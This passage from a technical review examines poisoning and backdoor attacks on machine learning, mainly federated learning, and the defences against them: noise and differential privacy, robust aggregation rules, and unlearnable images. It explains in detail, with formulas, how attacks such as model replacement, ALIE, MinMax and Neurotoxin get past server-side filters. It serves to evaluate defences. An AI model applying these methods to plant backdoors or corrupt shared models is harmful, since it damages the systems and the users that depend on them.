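| Poison Frogs | 100% | 30% | 92.1% | 79.1% |

The defence lowers accuracy by about two points when the network is trained from scratch, but by 13 when the last layer is retrained. Accuracy rose in the MetaPoison test only because the undefended network had trained without the usual crops and flips. That difference may also explain some of the fall in attack success. Against gradient matching, the defence did as well as Geiping and colleagues' poison-aware training and took 37 minutes instead of four and a half hours.

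Friendly noise, the optimised part of the method, seems to contribute less than its name suggests. Used alone, it left gradient matching with a 10% success rate, while uniform noise alone stopped the attack and gave nearly the same accuracy as the full method. Combining the two does give accuracy about two percentage points higher than strong Gaussian noise alone.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't prepare for the random part because there are too many possible noise patterns. Researchers made the same argument for random resizing as a defence against evasion, but attackers defeated it by averaging over random draws. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who added similar noise while preparing Sleeper Agent poisons. The attack's success rate against the defended network rose from 21.5% to about 31%, with error margins of eight to nine points on each figure. The defence withstood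 this attack, but the test doesn't rule out a more effective attack.

### Limiting the influence of each sample

Differentially private training distorts the gradients instead of the pictures. Researchers designed it to hide whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In the usual version, DP-SGD, the program computes a separate gradient for each sample, shortens any that exceed a set length (clipping), and adds Gaussian noise before updating the parameters. This limits how much the model depends on any one record, including a poisoned one.

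The formal definition limits how much one sample can matter. Changing a single training sample may change the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^γ. (The literature calls this parameter ε, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on poisoning. If P is the probability that a model trained on clean data classifies the attacker's target correctly, then after the attacker changes k samples

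probability of a correct answer ≥ e^(−kγ) · P.

Each changed sample can multiply the probability P by as little as e^(−γ), and these factors compound. If P starts at 95% and γ is 0.1, the guarantee falls to 86% after one poisoned sample, 35% after ten, and 0.6% after fifty. An attacker who alters 1% of CIFAR-10 changes 500 samples, and a guarantee of even 58% would then require γ = 0.001, and therefore far more noise. DP-SGD satisfies only a weaker definition with a small extra allowance, so its guarantee can fall to zero.

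These are worst cases. Ma and colleagues' own attacks did less damage than the bound allows, though they still succeeded with enough poisoned samples.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found the same weakness in practice. They retrained a simple classifier of shopping records on data poisoned with the Poison Frogs method. Against a single poisoned record, clipping cut the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%, with a relative accuracy loss below 10%. When the attacker could add more records, the success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping level, and the average number of poisoned records needed rose only from about one to five. Clipping limits the size of each gradient, but several gradients that point the same way still add up. Heavy noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the classifier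 lost three quarters of its accuracy.

Clipping can also help against false labels. When randomly flipped labels amounted to 40% of the clean data, clipping cut the relative accuracy loss of a small clothing classifier from 2.8% to 1.1%. It gave no benefit against a stronger untargeted attack, and one setting increased the loss.

Mixing seems to offer a better trade-off than DP-SGD between accuracy and protection against targeted poison. In Borgnia and colleagues' 2020 tests, DP-SGD with little noise cut the success rate of gradient matching only from 90% to 77%. More noise cut it to 1%, but clean accuracy fell to 81.6%, and an informed attacker still succeeded 40% of the time.

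Their 2021 paper combines the two ideas. Averaging k pictures before adding noise makes the privacy guarantee at least k times stronger, because each picture contributes only 1/k of the blend:

γ ≤ T/(kσ),

where T is the number of blends and σ is the noise scale relative to the largest total difference between two pictures. For CIFAR-10 that difference can reach 3,072, one unit for every colour value. With noise of 16/255 per value, four-way mixing and 50,000 blends, the limit on γ is about 600 million, which guarantees nothing. In practice, MaxUp with noise of that strength stopped even the adaptive gradient-matching attack completely.

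### Unlearnable images and artists' cloaks

A second body of evidence comes from people who poison their own data. A photographer or a social media company may add faint changes to images before publishing them, so that a model trained on them without permission performs badly. Researchers call such images unlearnable. This is untargeted clean-label poisoning, and the model trainer tries to remove it by distorting the images. The trainer has the advantage of moving second. Published images can't change, but the trainer can try one distortion after another and check how well the resulting model does on clean test images.

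Protection also requires altering nearly all the data. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, a network trained on only the clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 82.3% accuracy. Adding the poisoned nine tenths raised this to 85.3%, so the altered pictures helped the model little but did not harm it. Protecting particular people is easier. Altering the face images of selected users cut a recognition model's accuracy on those users from 86% to 8%.

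Many early protections fail against simple treatments. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) tested UEraser, which applies strong random alterations during training and raised accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 data from 19.95% to 91.97%. Ordinary rotations, resizing, flips, brightness changes and greyscale reached 88.97%. Another protection blurs each class differently. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) undid much of this with random sharpening and a frequency filter, which raised accuracy by 55 points on CIFAR-10 and 40 on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

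Newer protections are designed to withstand compression. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 75 improved accuracy on four kinds of protected images by an average of 38%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed stable. It then computed the protective changes through a differentiable version of JPEG, much as an attacker computes gradients through a defence. The new changes worked about equally well with and without compression.

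Other papers alter the images in a different way. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses only linear classifiers to compute the changes and reports strong resistance to JPEG. *DiffUE* (2026) alters images with a diffusion model. After JPEG compression, a network trained on its CIFAR-10 images reached 17% accuracy, compared with 45% for an older pixel-noise method. With UEraser, accuracy was 82% against the next-best protection but only 14% against DiffUE.

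These protections have limits too. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads its changes over coarse and fine detail. Accuracy stayed at 11% under JPEG compression at quality 90, but rose to 25% at quality 50 and 55% at quality 10. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) tested one version of its protection on CIFAR-10 in 14 training settings. Accuracy averaged 33% but recovered to 79–84% in four settings, any one of which would be enough for a trainer.

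Artists use similar protections, often called cloaks, against image generators. Glaze and Nightshade are the best-known tools. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trainer can detect cloaked images and remove the protective changes. Because the tools are widely available, a trainer can cloak any number of pictures and learn what the changes look like.

### Poison that distortion leaves in place

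Mild distortion can't remove large triggers or ordinary objects used as triggers. In the example of houses labelled as fighter planes, any treatment that leaves a door recognisable will probably leave the white cross on it recognisable too. Liu and colleagues designed friendly noise only for small changes, and argue that a single check of the data would easily find larger ones. That seems optimistic when the trigger is something that could plausibly be in the picture. Adding noise also leaves the false label in place, and mixing can only dilute it with correct labels.

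OWASP's *Development-time threats* warns that distortion has no effect on poison that an attacker inserts afterwards, for instance by breaking into the store of distorted data. It suggests distorting the data inside a separate, trusted training environment. It also advises keeping the original data to test different amounts of distortion, though these tests can't be conclusive because a real attacker may use a cleverer poison.

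OWASP's examples under this heading are a poor guide to whether distorting training data works. TRIM removes samples with unusually high loss, and local intrinsic dimensionality is used to find and remove outliers. STRIP does distort inputs, but only to detect backdoors once the model is in use: if the model's answer stays the same under heavy changes, the input probably contains a trigger. Bagging trains several models on different subsets of the data. Good results for any of these methods do not show that adding noise to a training set or compressing it will remove the poison.

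## Does federated learning make poisoning harder or easier?

Federated learning makes poisoning harder for an attacker who can only tamper with data and wants to lower the accuracy of a large system. It can make poisoning much easier for an attacker who controls a few participants and wants to plant a backdoor, because participants can send the server any update they like. The developer also can't inspect or distort the training data, because it stays on the participants' devices, and malicious participants won't clean their own data.

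### One round of training

In the standard method, federated averaging, a central server coordinates the clients. One round goes as follows:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current parameters θ.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for a few epochs.
3. Each client sends back an update u, the difference between its new parameters and θ.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model.

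With m clients in the round, the last stage is

new θ = θ + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ) / m.

Some servers multiply the average update by a learning rate before adding it to the model. Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds and often continues after release, so an attacker who misses one round can wait for another.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of federated learning system. Cross-device systems have a few thousand to billions of clients, usually phones, and the server picks a small fraction of them in each round. Google's Gboard keyboard, with about a billion installations, learns to predict the next word this way. Cross-silo systems have two to a hundred clients, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

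### The case for and against

Federated learning has no central store of data for an attacker to corrupt. If an attacker tampers with the data on one phone out of a million, the server will seldom pick that phone to train on. When it does, the other clients' updates dilute the poisoned one, and updates from other clients in later rounds tend to overwrite what remains.

On the other hand, the server can't check a client's data or how the client trained on it. To protect clients' privacy, many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. The server then can't examine individual updates or trace a bad one to its sender. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) notes that this makes attacks and accidental failures harder to detect and correct.

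Honest updates also differ a great deal, since one person's messages or photographs are unlike another's. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, warn that attackers can exploit these differences, presumably because a malicious update is less conspicuous among varied honest ones. (Every client also receives the model's parameters, which helps with evasion.)

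OWASP says that spreading the data can reduce some risks, but it warns that a large network of clients gives poisoners more ways in and that federated learning needs additional controls against poisoning. Its page on development-time threats does not list federated learning among the controls for data poisoning. A developer who adopts federated learning for privacy should therefore treat poisoning as an added risk to manage.

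### How one client can dominate the average

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that an attacker who simply trains on backdoored data and submits the resulting update achieves little, because averaging dilutes it. Their alternative, model replacement, exploits the lack of any limit on the size of an update in plain averaging.

Suppose 100 clients take part in a round, and one of the model's parameters is currently 0.30. The attacker wants it to be 0.80. Training has nearly finished, so the 99 honest updates roughly cancel out. If the attacker sends an update of +0.50, the average moves the parameter by only 0.005. If he sends +50, the average moves it by 0.50, to exactly where he wants it. The same scaling works for all the parameters at once. If R is the model that the attacker wants, his update is

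u = m · (R − θ),

and the server's division by m cancels the multiplication.

Some servers give clients with more data a larger weight. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that an attacker can account for this by scaling his update according to his own weight. If the server relies on clients to report how much data they have, he can also exaggerate the amount.

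Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10 and on a word predictor trained on Reddit posts. A single attacker, picked in a single round, brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction system with 80,000 participants, an attacker needed to control only eight, or 0.01%, to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. An attacker who could change only the participants' data, and not their updates, needed 400, about fifty times as many.

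As with other backdoors, the developer won't detect the attack from the usual accuracy figures. The trigger can be something that occurs naturally, such as a racing stripe on a car or the opening words of a sentence, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any input after the model is released, unlike in the missile example with its painted crosses.

However, later rounds of honest training can gradually erase a backdoor when only one client attacks, according to *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026). The paper also describes model replacement as less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds, because replacement assumes a more powerful attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found, though, that an attacker controlling less than 1% of participants could maintain a backdoor.

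Model replacement also depends on a very large update, which is easy to shrink. Norm-bounding scales down any update whose L2 norm exceeds a set limit. In the example above, this would bring the attacker's +50 much closer to the size of an honest update, and the other 99 clients would dilute it again.

### Splitting a trigger among clients

If several malicious clients train on the same trigger, their updates may look suspicious. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed the distributed backdoor attack, which exploits the fact that the server combines updates without seeing the data behind them. The attacker divides the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on. No client's data contains the whole trigger, but the shared model learns all the pieces, and an input that contains them together activates the backdoor. According to *A Survey on Vulnerability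 of Federated Learning* (2023), the pieces in the original attack were coloured rectangles near the corners of a picture, and the clients also scaled up their updates.

Later papers disagree about how well distributed backdoors work. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, report that they succeed more often than ordinary backdoors when a central server combines the updates. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) says that splitting the trigger weakens the attack, so the attacker needs more poisoned samples, which can make the attack visible in the combined updates. Both may be right, since an attacker can make up for a weaker trigger by poisoning more samples.

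In systems without a server, clients exchange updates directly with their neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the success of a distributed backdoor in such a system depended on where the attackers were in the network.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most research on untargeted poisoning assumes an implausibly strong attacker. Earlier studies typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and let the attacker control 20–50% of them. To control even a quarter of Gboard's installations, an attacker would need 250 million phones.

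"Back to the Drawing Board" (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) describes two attackers as realistic in cross-device systems. One can alter the data on up to 0.1% of clients but cannot control the training software. The other can break into up to 0.01% of clients and send any updates from them. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions with specialists, not from measurements of real attacks.

The argument for the lower limit is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and disable their protections, rent access to a network of hijacked devices, or build such a network by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and keep adapting the code as the app changed. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million before any of that work. Someone with this much access could make more money from bank fraud or stolen passwords.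 An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of the phones, but could probably also tamper with the server.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these two attackers against plain averaging on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Clients | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
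|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowered accuracy by 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1 points, and model poisoning lowered it by 10.0, 3.7 and 9.0 points. Earlier papers had claimed that a single malicious client could stop a model trained with plain averaging from learning at all, but Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude from their results that plain averaging is "highly robust". That seems generous for model poisoning, because losing nine or ten points to one client in ten thousand would be a serious failure in most products.

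The table uses the figures from the paper's introduction, but the results section gives the FEMNIST losses as about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, nearly the reverse of the table. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning also can't describe a fixed group of compromised devices, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

More importantly, the accuracies come from the best round of each training run, not the last. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that under plain averaging, model poisoning prevents all further learning as soon as the server picks one compromised client. A model that reached 73% and then collapsed would still be reported at 73%. A developer who tests every round and keeps the best version would get that result, but one who deploys the final model might not.

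Plain averaging withstands poisoning mainly because the server rarely selects an attacker. In the FEMNIST test, the server made 25,000 selections, 50 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, it would select one about two or three times in the whole run. But Shejwalkar and colleagues say real systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round. At the same share of attackers, about 39% of those rounds would include at least one. A system large enough to keep the share of attackers this low may therefore still select them regularly, because it may also use more clients per round.

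The evidence that federated learning resists poisoning is much stronger when simple defences are used. With 1% of clients compromised, a hundred times the realistic limit for model poisoning, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. This held for both norm-bounding, which takes hardly more computation than plain averaging, and more elaborate rules for filtering updates. In a longer test with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding and did not fall with two of the filtering rules.

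Limiting how much data each client may use also helps against data poisoning. In the tests above, each compromised client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled samples, while an honest client had only about 20 samples in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited poisoners to a thousand times the honest average, poisoning had a negligible effect on these two datasets, even when 1% of clients were compromised and the server used plain averaging.

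For cross-silo systems, they found that data poisoning had no noticeable effect, even with plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning there, but they argue that it is unlikely because the participants are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software, so an attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there throughout training. That is plausible, but an attacker who succeeded would take part in every round.

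### Backdoors with few chances to attack

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted poisoning, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors. They note that simply changing labels can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, though the same method has no effect on overall accuracy.

In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. The server used norm-bounding and picked the attacker only at random. Because honest training is predictable, the attacker could simulate the next few rounds and design an update that those rounds were unlikely to erase. On CIFAR-10, only 100 of the 20,000 updates were malicious, all in the first quarter of training. At the end, the backdoor still worked on 60% of inputs with the trigger, compared with 20% for an attack that did not plan ahead. Planning ahead also helped with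 word prediction, but made little difference in a test on tweet sentiment.

This attacker is still stronger than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, because he sent 0.5% of all updates, fifty times their limit for model poisoning. The attack also failed against some stricter rules for combining updates. But it shows that norm-bounding, which works well against untargeted poisoning, cannot rule out a backdoor by itself.

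### Fake clients

An attacker who can register fake clients, for instance by running many copies of the app in emulators, may not need to hijack any phones. This makes it much easier to control a large share of the clients. MPAF and PoisonedFL are two attacks that use fake clients. In MPAF, every fake client pulls the shared model towards a bad one. PoisonedFL keeps the malicious updates pointing in a consistent direction across rounds so that their effects don't cancel out.

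Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that no clients are fake. They argue that a company whose system admits millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. This advice is reasonable, but their conclusion holds only for systems with good checks. They cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows both that companies can detect such accounts and that attackers can create them in enormous numbers. Fake clients are harder to keep out of open projects that let anyone join.

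### Attackers who do not coordinate

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, accept that hijacking and coordinating a large network of phones is impractical, and that identity checks may catch fake clients. They propose an attack in which malware would infect the phones and each phone would poison its own updates, without instructions or communication with the others. Every client can see how the shared model changes from round to round, which gives a rough idea of how much honest updates vary. Each infected phone can use this to shift its update in a harmful direction without standing out.

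In most of their tests, 20% of the clients were malicious. The table shows results on Purchase, where the server picked 1% of the 10,000 clients each round. Trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and SignGuard are designed to discard extreme or unusual updates, while FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes from trusted data.

| Server's rule | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to XFED | Points lost to MPAF | Points lost to PoisonedFL |
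|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1% | 70.7 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 74.0% | 61.0 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 74.8% | 40.2 | 45.2 | 41.4 |
| SignGuard | 74.7% | 72.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| FLTrust | 74.2% | 2.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

At this share, plain averaging was useless against all three attacks. XFED did no better than the fake clients against the first three rules, but it got past SignGuard, which stopped the other two attacks. Only FLTrust withstood all three. With 5% of the clients malicious, SignGuard still lost 22.5 points under XFED.

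Mouri and colleagues disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that plain averaging is enough, but their experiments don't settle the disagreement. The lowest share of attackers they tested was 1%, a hundred times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit of 0.01% for model poisoning, and their main results use 20%. The two teams also measure damage differently. Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last tenth of training, so their figures include a late collapse that a best-round score would miss. They didn't test norm-bounding on its own, although it is the low-compute defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

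Removing the need for coordination only partly answers the objection about cost. The attacker no longer needs a command server, which investigators could find and shut down, but still has to infect the phones, take control of their training software and remain undetected. Those tasks made up most of the cost in Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument. For Gboard, 20% would mean 200 million phones. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware such as Triada and Joker as evidence that silent infection is possible, but they don't show that any campaign has reached 20% of a large app's users.

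Most of their other tests simulate 30 to 200 clients, as in a cross-silo system. They describe breaking into several well-protected organisations as extremely difficult, and compromising a fifth of 50 hospitals would mean breaking into ten.

The cost objection is much weaker for small cross-device systems. In an app with 2,000 users, 5% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500 at Shejwalkar and colleagues' price. The developer can't rely on the 0.01% limit, and should test the system with an attacker controlling several per cent of its clients.

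## Can the server filter out poisoned updates?

A server can stop most large, crude poisoned updates by replacing the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, a formula that limits how far a few bad updates can move the model. Attackers can get past many of these rules with small changes that look like ordinary differences between clients, and these changes can be bigger when the clients' data differ more. The rule with the best record against attempts to ruin accuracy compares each update with one the server computes from its own trusted data. Many servers have no such data, and the rule lets some backdoors through.

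### Replacing the average

Researchers call a client that may send anything "Byzantine", a term from a 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues. Blanchard and colleagues showed in 2017 that no weighted average can withstand even one such client. The three best-known replacements for averaging require only the updates. Suppose m clients send updates u₁ to uₘ, and the server expects at most f of them to be malicious.

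- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the median of the m values.
- The trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately. It drops the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the remaining m − 2f.
- Krum keeps one client's whole update and discards the rest. Each client i gets a score, s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², where the sum runs over the m − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ. The update with the lowest score wins. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 clients.

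Suppose five clients, one of them malicious, train a model with two parameters. With f = 1, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to the two nearest others. For client A, these squared distances are 0.05 (to C) and 0.08 (to B).

| Client | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.13 |
| B | (1.2, 1.8) | 0.33 |
| C | (0.8, 2.1) | 0.18 |
| D | (1.1, 2.3) | 0.23 |
| E (malicious) | (−10, 20) | 874 |

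The average of the four honest updates is (1.03, 2.05). The table below shows the result of applying each rule to all five updates. The next part explains the rules in the last two rows.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (−1.18, 5.64) |
| Median | (1.0, 2.1) |
| Trimmed mean | (0.97, 2.13) |
| Krum | (1.0, 2.0) |
| Norm clipping, limit 3 | (0.55, 2.18) |
| FLTrust, trusted update (1, 2) | (0.74, 1.99) |

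With the plain average, client E moves the first parameter in the wrong direction. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum practically ignore him.

Several later rules build on these. Multi-Krum averages multiple low-scoring updates instead of keeping one. Bulyan fixes a weakness in Krum that lets an attacker change one parameter enormously in a model with a million parameters without adding much to the overall distance. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select m − 2f updates, then applies a trimmed mean to them. This requires at least 4f + 3 clients. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Most of these rules require the server to see every update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

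### Clipping, trusted data and clustering

Norm clipping is another name for norm-bounding. With a length limit M, the formula is

u ← u / max(1, ‖u‖/M).

Client E's update has a length of 22.4, so a limit of 3 shrinks it to (−1.34, 2.68). The honest updates are all shorter than 3, so they stay the same. Clipping doesn't change the direction of E's update, so the first parameter still ends up at about half its proper value. Some servers add Gaussian noise after clipping to mask what remains of a backdoor. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the FLPoison benchmark, describes a version called CRFL that also applies randomized smoothing when the model is in use, which provides a certificate against backdoors of limited size.

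FLTrust needs a small, clean dataset on the server. In each round the server trains on it to produce an update of its own, u₀, and gives every client a trust score,

Sᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀)).

The cosine is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and negative for two that point in broadly opposite directions. The server rescales every update to the length of u₀ and takes an average weighted by trust:

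result = Σ Sᵢ · (‖u₀‖/‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ / Σ Sᵢ.

If u₀ is (1, 2), client E gets a trust score of 0.6, because his update changes the second parameter in the right direction. Rescaling turns his update into (−1, 2). FLTrust weakens the attack considerably but still uses his update.

FLAME, designed against backdoors, combines three steps:

1. Group the updates by direction with a clustering algorithm, and keep the group that contains the majority.
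2. Shorten any remaining update that is longer than the median length.
3. Average the updates, and add Gaussian noise in proportion to that median length.

Clustering should catch updates that point in an unusual direction, and clipping limits the size of the rest, so the server can add less noise than it would need if it relied on noise alone.

### Why a bounded error is not enough

The early rules came with proofs that malicious clients can cause only a limited error. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean for clients whose data all come from the same source. With m clients holding n samples each, and a share α of the clients malicious, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

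α/√n + 1/√(nm).

They also proved that no rule can do substantially better, at least when the loss is shaped like a single bowl. Only the second term shrinks as more clients join. Ignoring constants, with 100 samples per client and 20% of clients malicious, the first term stays at 0.02 as the number of clients grows from a hundred to a million, while the second falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Attackers therefore cause nearly all of the remaining error in a very large system.

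An error of that size matters because an attacker can shift the model in the same direction every round, whereas honest errors vary between rounds and partly cancel. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) measured how small a shift does harm, using standard deviations of the values that different clients send for the same parameter. When they shifted every client's parameters by half a standard deviation, a small CIFAR-10 network's best accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. A shift of one standard deviation lowered it to 20.9%.

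### A small shift in every parameter

Baruch and colleagues turned this into an attack, usually called ALIE after the title of their paper. Suppose 12 of 50 clients are malicious, and the 38 honest values for some parameter follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To control the median, the attackers need 26 of the 50 values on their side. They have 12 of their own, so they need 14 honest clients whose values happen to lie further out than theirs. The other 24 honest values may lie on the near side:

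24/38 = 0.632.

On a bell curve, 63.2% of values lie below μ + 0.34σ. All 12 attackers therefore send μ + 0.34σ. About 14 honest values lie above that and 24 below, so the median lands exactly on the attackers' number. In general the largest safe shift, in standard deviations, is

z = Φ⁻¹( (m − ⌊m/2 + 1⌋) / (m − f) ),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The attackers do this for every parameter at once. They can estimate μ and σ from the data on their own 12 clients, so they don't have to see anyone else's update.

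The plain average would have moved by only 12/50 of the shift, or 0.08σ, so the median makes this attack about four times as strong. Even without an attack, chance alone typically puts the median of 50 values about 0.18σ from the mean, so a single poisoned round hardly looks unusual.

Krum does no better, because every honest update is unusual in some of its parameters. If the parameters vary independently, two honest updates differ by about 1.41σ per parameter, while the malicious update differs from an honest one by about 1.06σ. The malicious update also has 11 identical copies at distance zero, so Krum is likely to choose it as the most typical update.

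In a CIFAR-10 test with 20% of clients malicious, ALIE reduced accuracy by 66% of its original value under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under the plain average. The attackers shifted each parameter by a full standard deviation, more than three times what the formula above allows for that many attackers, and still evaded the defences. The server can't return to the plain average, because a single huge update would then wreck the model. Baruch and colleagues point out that the attackers could use one client to send that update and the others to make the small shift.

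The same way of disguising updates also works for backdoors. In one test, 12 of 51 clients trained the model to output a chosen class for any CIFAR-10 picture with a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner. They kept each parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the average.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
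| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

The robust rules concentrated the backdoor instead of diluting it as plain averaging did, but this depends on the strength of the attack. With a larger shift on handwritten digits, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging too.

ALIE is weaker when attackers are few. Four attackers among 20 clients can shift the median by only about 0.16σ. In a test with the same numbers of attackers and clients and uneven data, *PoCQ* (2026) found that plain averaging gave the highest accuracy of seven methods, because the attack did less harm than occasionally rejecting honest updates.

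### Reversing the average, and hiding in the crowd

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta exploited a different gap in the proofs. Rules such as the median and Krum come with a limit on the distance between their result and the honest average, but no guarantee that the two point the same way. In inner product manipulation, every malicious client sends

−ε · ū,

where ū is the average honest update. Suppose ū has length 1 and the proof allows an error of 2. A result of −0.5ū is only 1.5 away from ū, so the proof holds, yet the model moves backwards. With ε = 0.5, the malicious update is half as long as the honest average, so a length limit won't catch it. If honest updates point in many directions, their average is short and −0.5ū lies near the middle of the crowd, which is where the median and Krum look for an honest value. The plain average copes better: with 12 attackers among 50 clients, the result is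 0.64ū, which is slower training in the right direction.

Fang and colleagues tailored their attack to the server's rule. The version for Krum works as follows:

1. Train honestly on the malicious clients' own data to estimate whether each parameter should rise or fall.
2. Build an update that pushes every parameter the other way by the same amount, λ.
3. Run Krum on the attacker's own computer and search for a λ at which it selects the malicious update. If the search fails, add further malicious updates in support.

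They made a similar attack for the trimmed mean, and *FoggyTrust* (2026) notes that both severely degraded the rules they targeted.

MinMax, by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, doesn't require knowledge of the rule. The attacker starts from the honest average and moves in a harmful direction p, usually the opposite of the average itself:

u = ū + γp.

The attacker chooses the largest γ for which the poisoned update u is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A variant called MinSum instead limits the sum of the squared distances between u and the honest updates.

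In the example with five clients, the two honest updates furthest apart are B's and D's, at a distance of 0.51. Under MinMax, client E could send (0.91, 1.83), which would not stand out as malicious but would do little harm, moving the plain average only from (1.03, 2.05) to (1.00, 2.01). If the honest updates were spread ten times as widely around the same average, E could send (−0.10, −0.19), which points in the opposite direction to that average. The harm MinMax can do therefore depends on how much the honest updates differ. Zhang and colleagues found that MinMax and MinSum worked better on unevenly distributed data.

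### Backdoors that honest training leaves alone

A backdoor has to get past the server's filter and then survive honest updates in later rounds. An edge-case backdoor uses naturally rare inputs as its trigger. For example, an attacker can mislabel digits from old Swedish handwritten records when the system is learning to read modern handwriting. Such digits are rare in ordinary test sets and in honest clients' data, so honest updates do little to correct the false labels. If the server limits the length of updates, the attacker can use projected gradient descent, which pulls the model back inside the limit during training.

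The Neurotoxin attack relies on the fact that a small share of the parameters accounts for most of the length of an honest update. The attacker finds the parameters that the current gradient changes least and trains the backdoor only in those. Honest clients seldom change them, so the backdoor lasts longer. The attacker also clips the update so that it doesn't stand out.

### When honest clients differ

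Filtering rules that use only the updates treat typical updates as honest, so they can also filter out what honest users contribute. Suppose five phones train a keyboard model, and two of the users often type a word that the other three never use. The five updates to one parameter might be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.4, but the median is 0, so if the server uses the median, the shared model learns nothing about the word, even though nobody has attacked it.

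Krum is affected most when clients' data differ, because it keeps only one client's update and there may be no client whose data are representative. In *PoCQ*, its accuracy on unevenly distributed data averaged 45.97%, compared with 76.83% for the paper's own method. *SpectralKrum* (2025) reports 26–28% for Krum, below the median's accuracy. According to the paper, honest updates can form several clusters when clients' data differ. Krum may then jump between clusters or select an attacker's update that lies between them. The geometric median may settle at a point that suits none of the clients.

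Natural differences between clients also make malicious updates harder to detect, especially when the changes are small (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *GuardFed*). Clustering doesn't necessarily help, because honest updates may be scattered while carefully made malicious ones form a tight group that the server accepts, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *EnCAgg*. In the mimic attack, the malicious clients copy one honest client's update. No filter can tell the copies from the original, and the model becomes biased towards that client's data at the expense of everyone else's.

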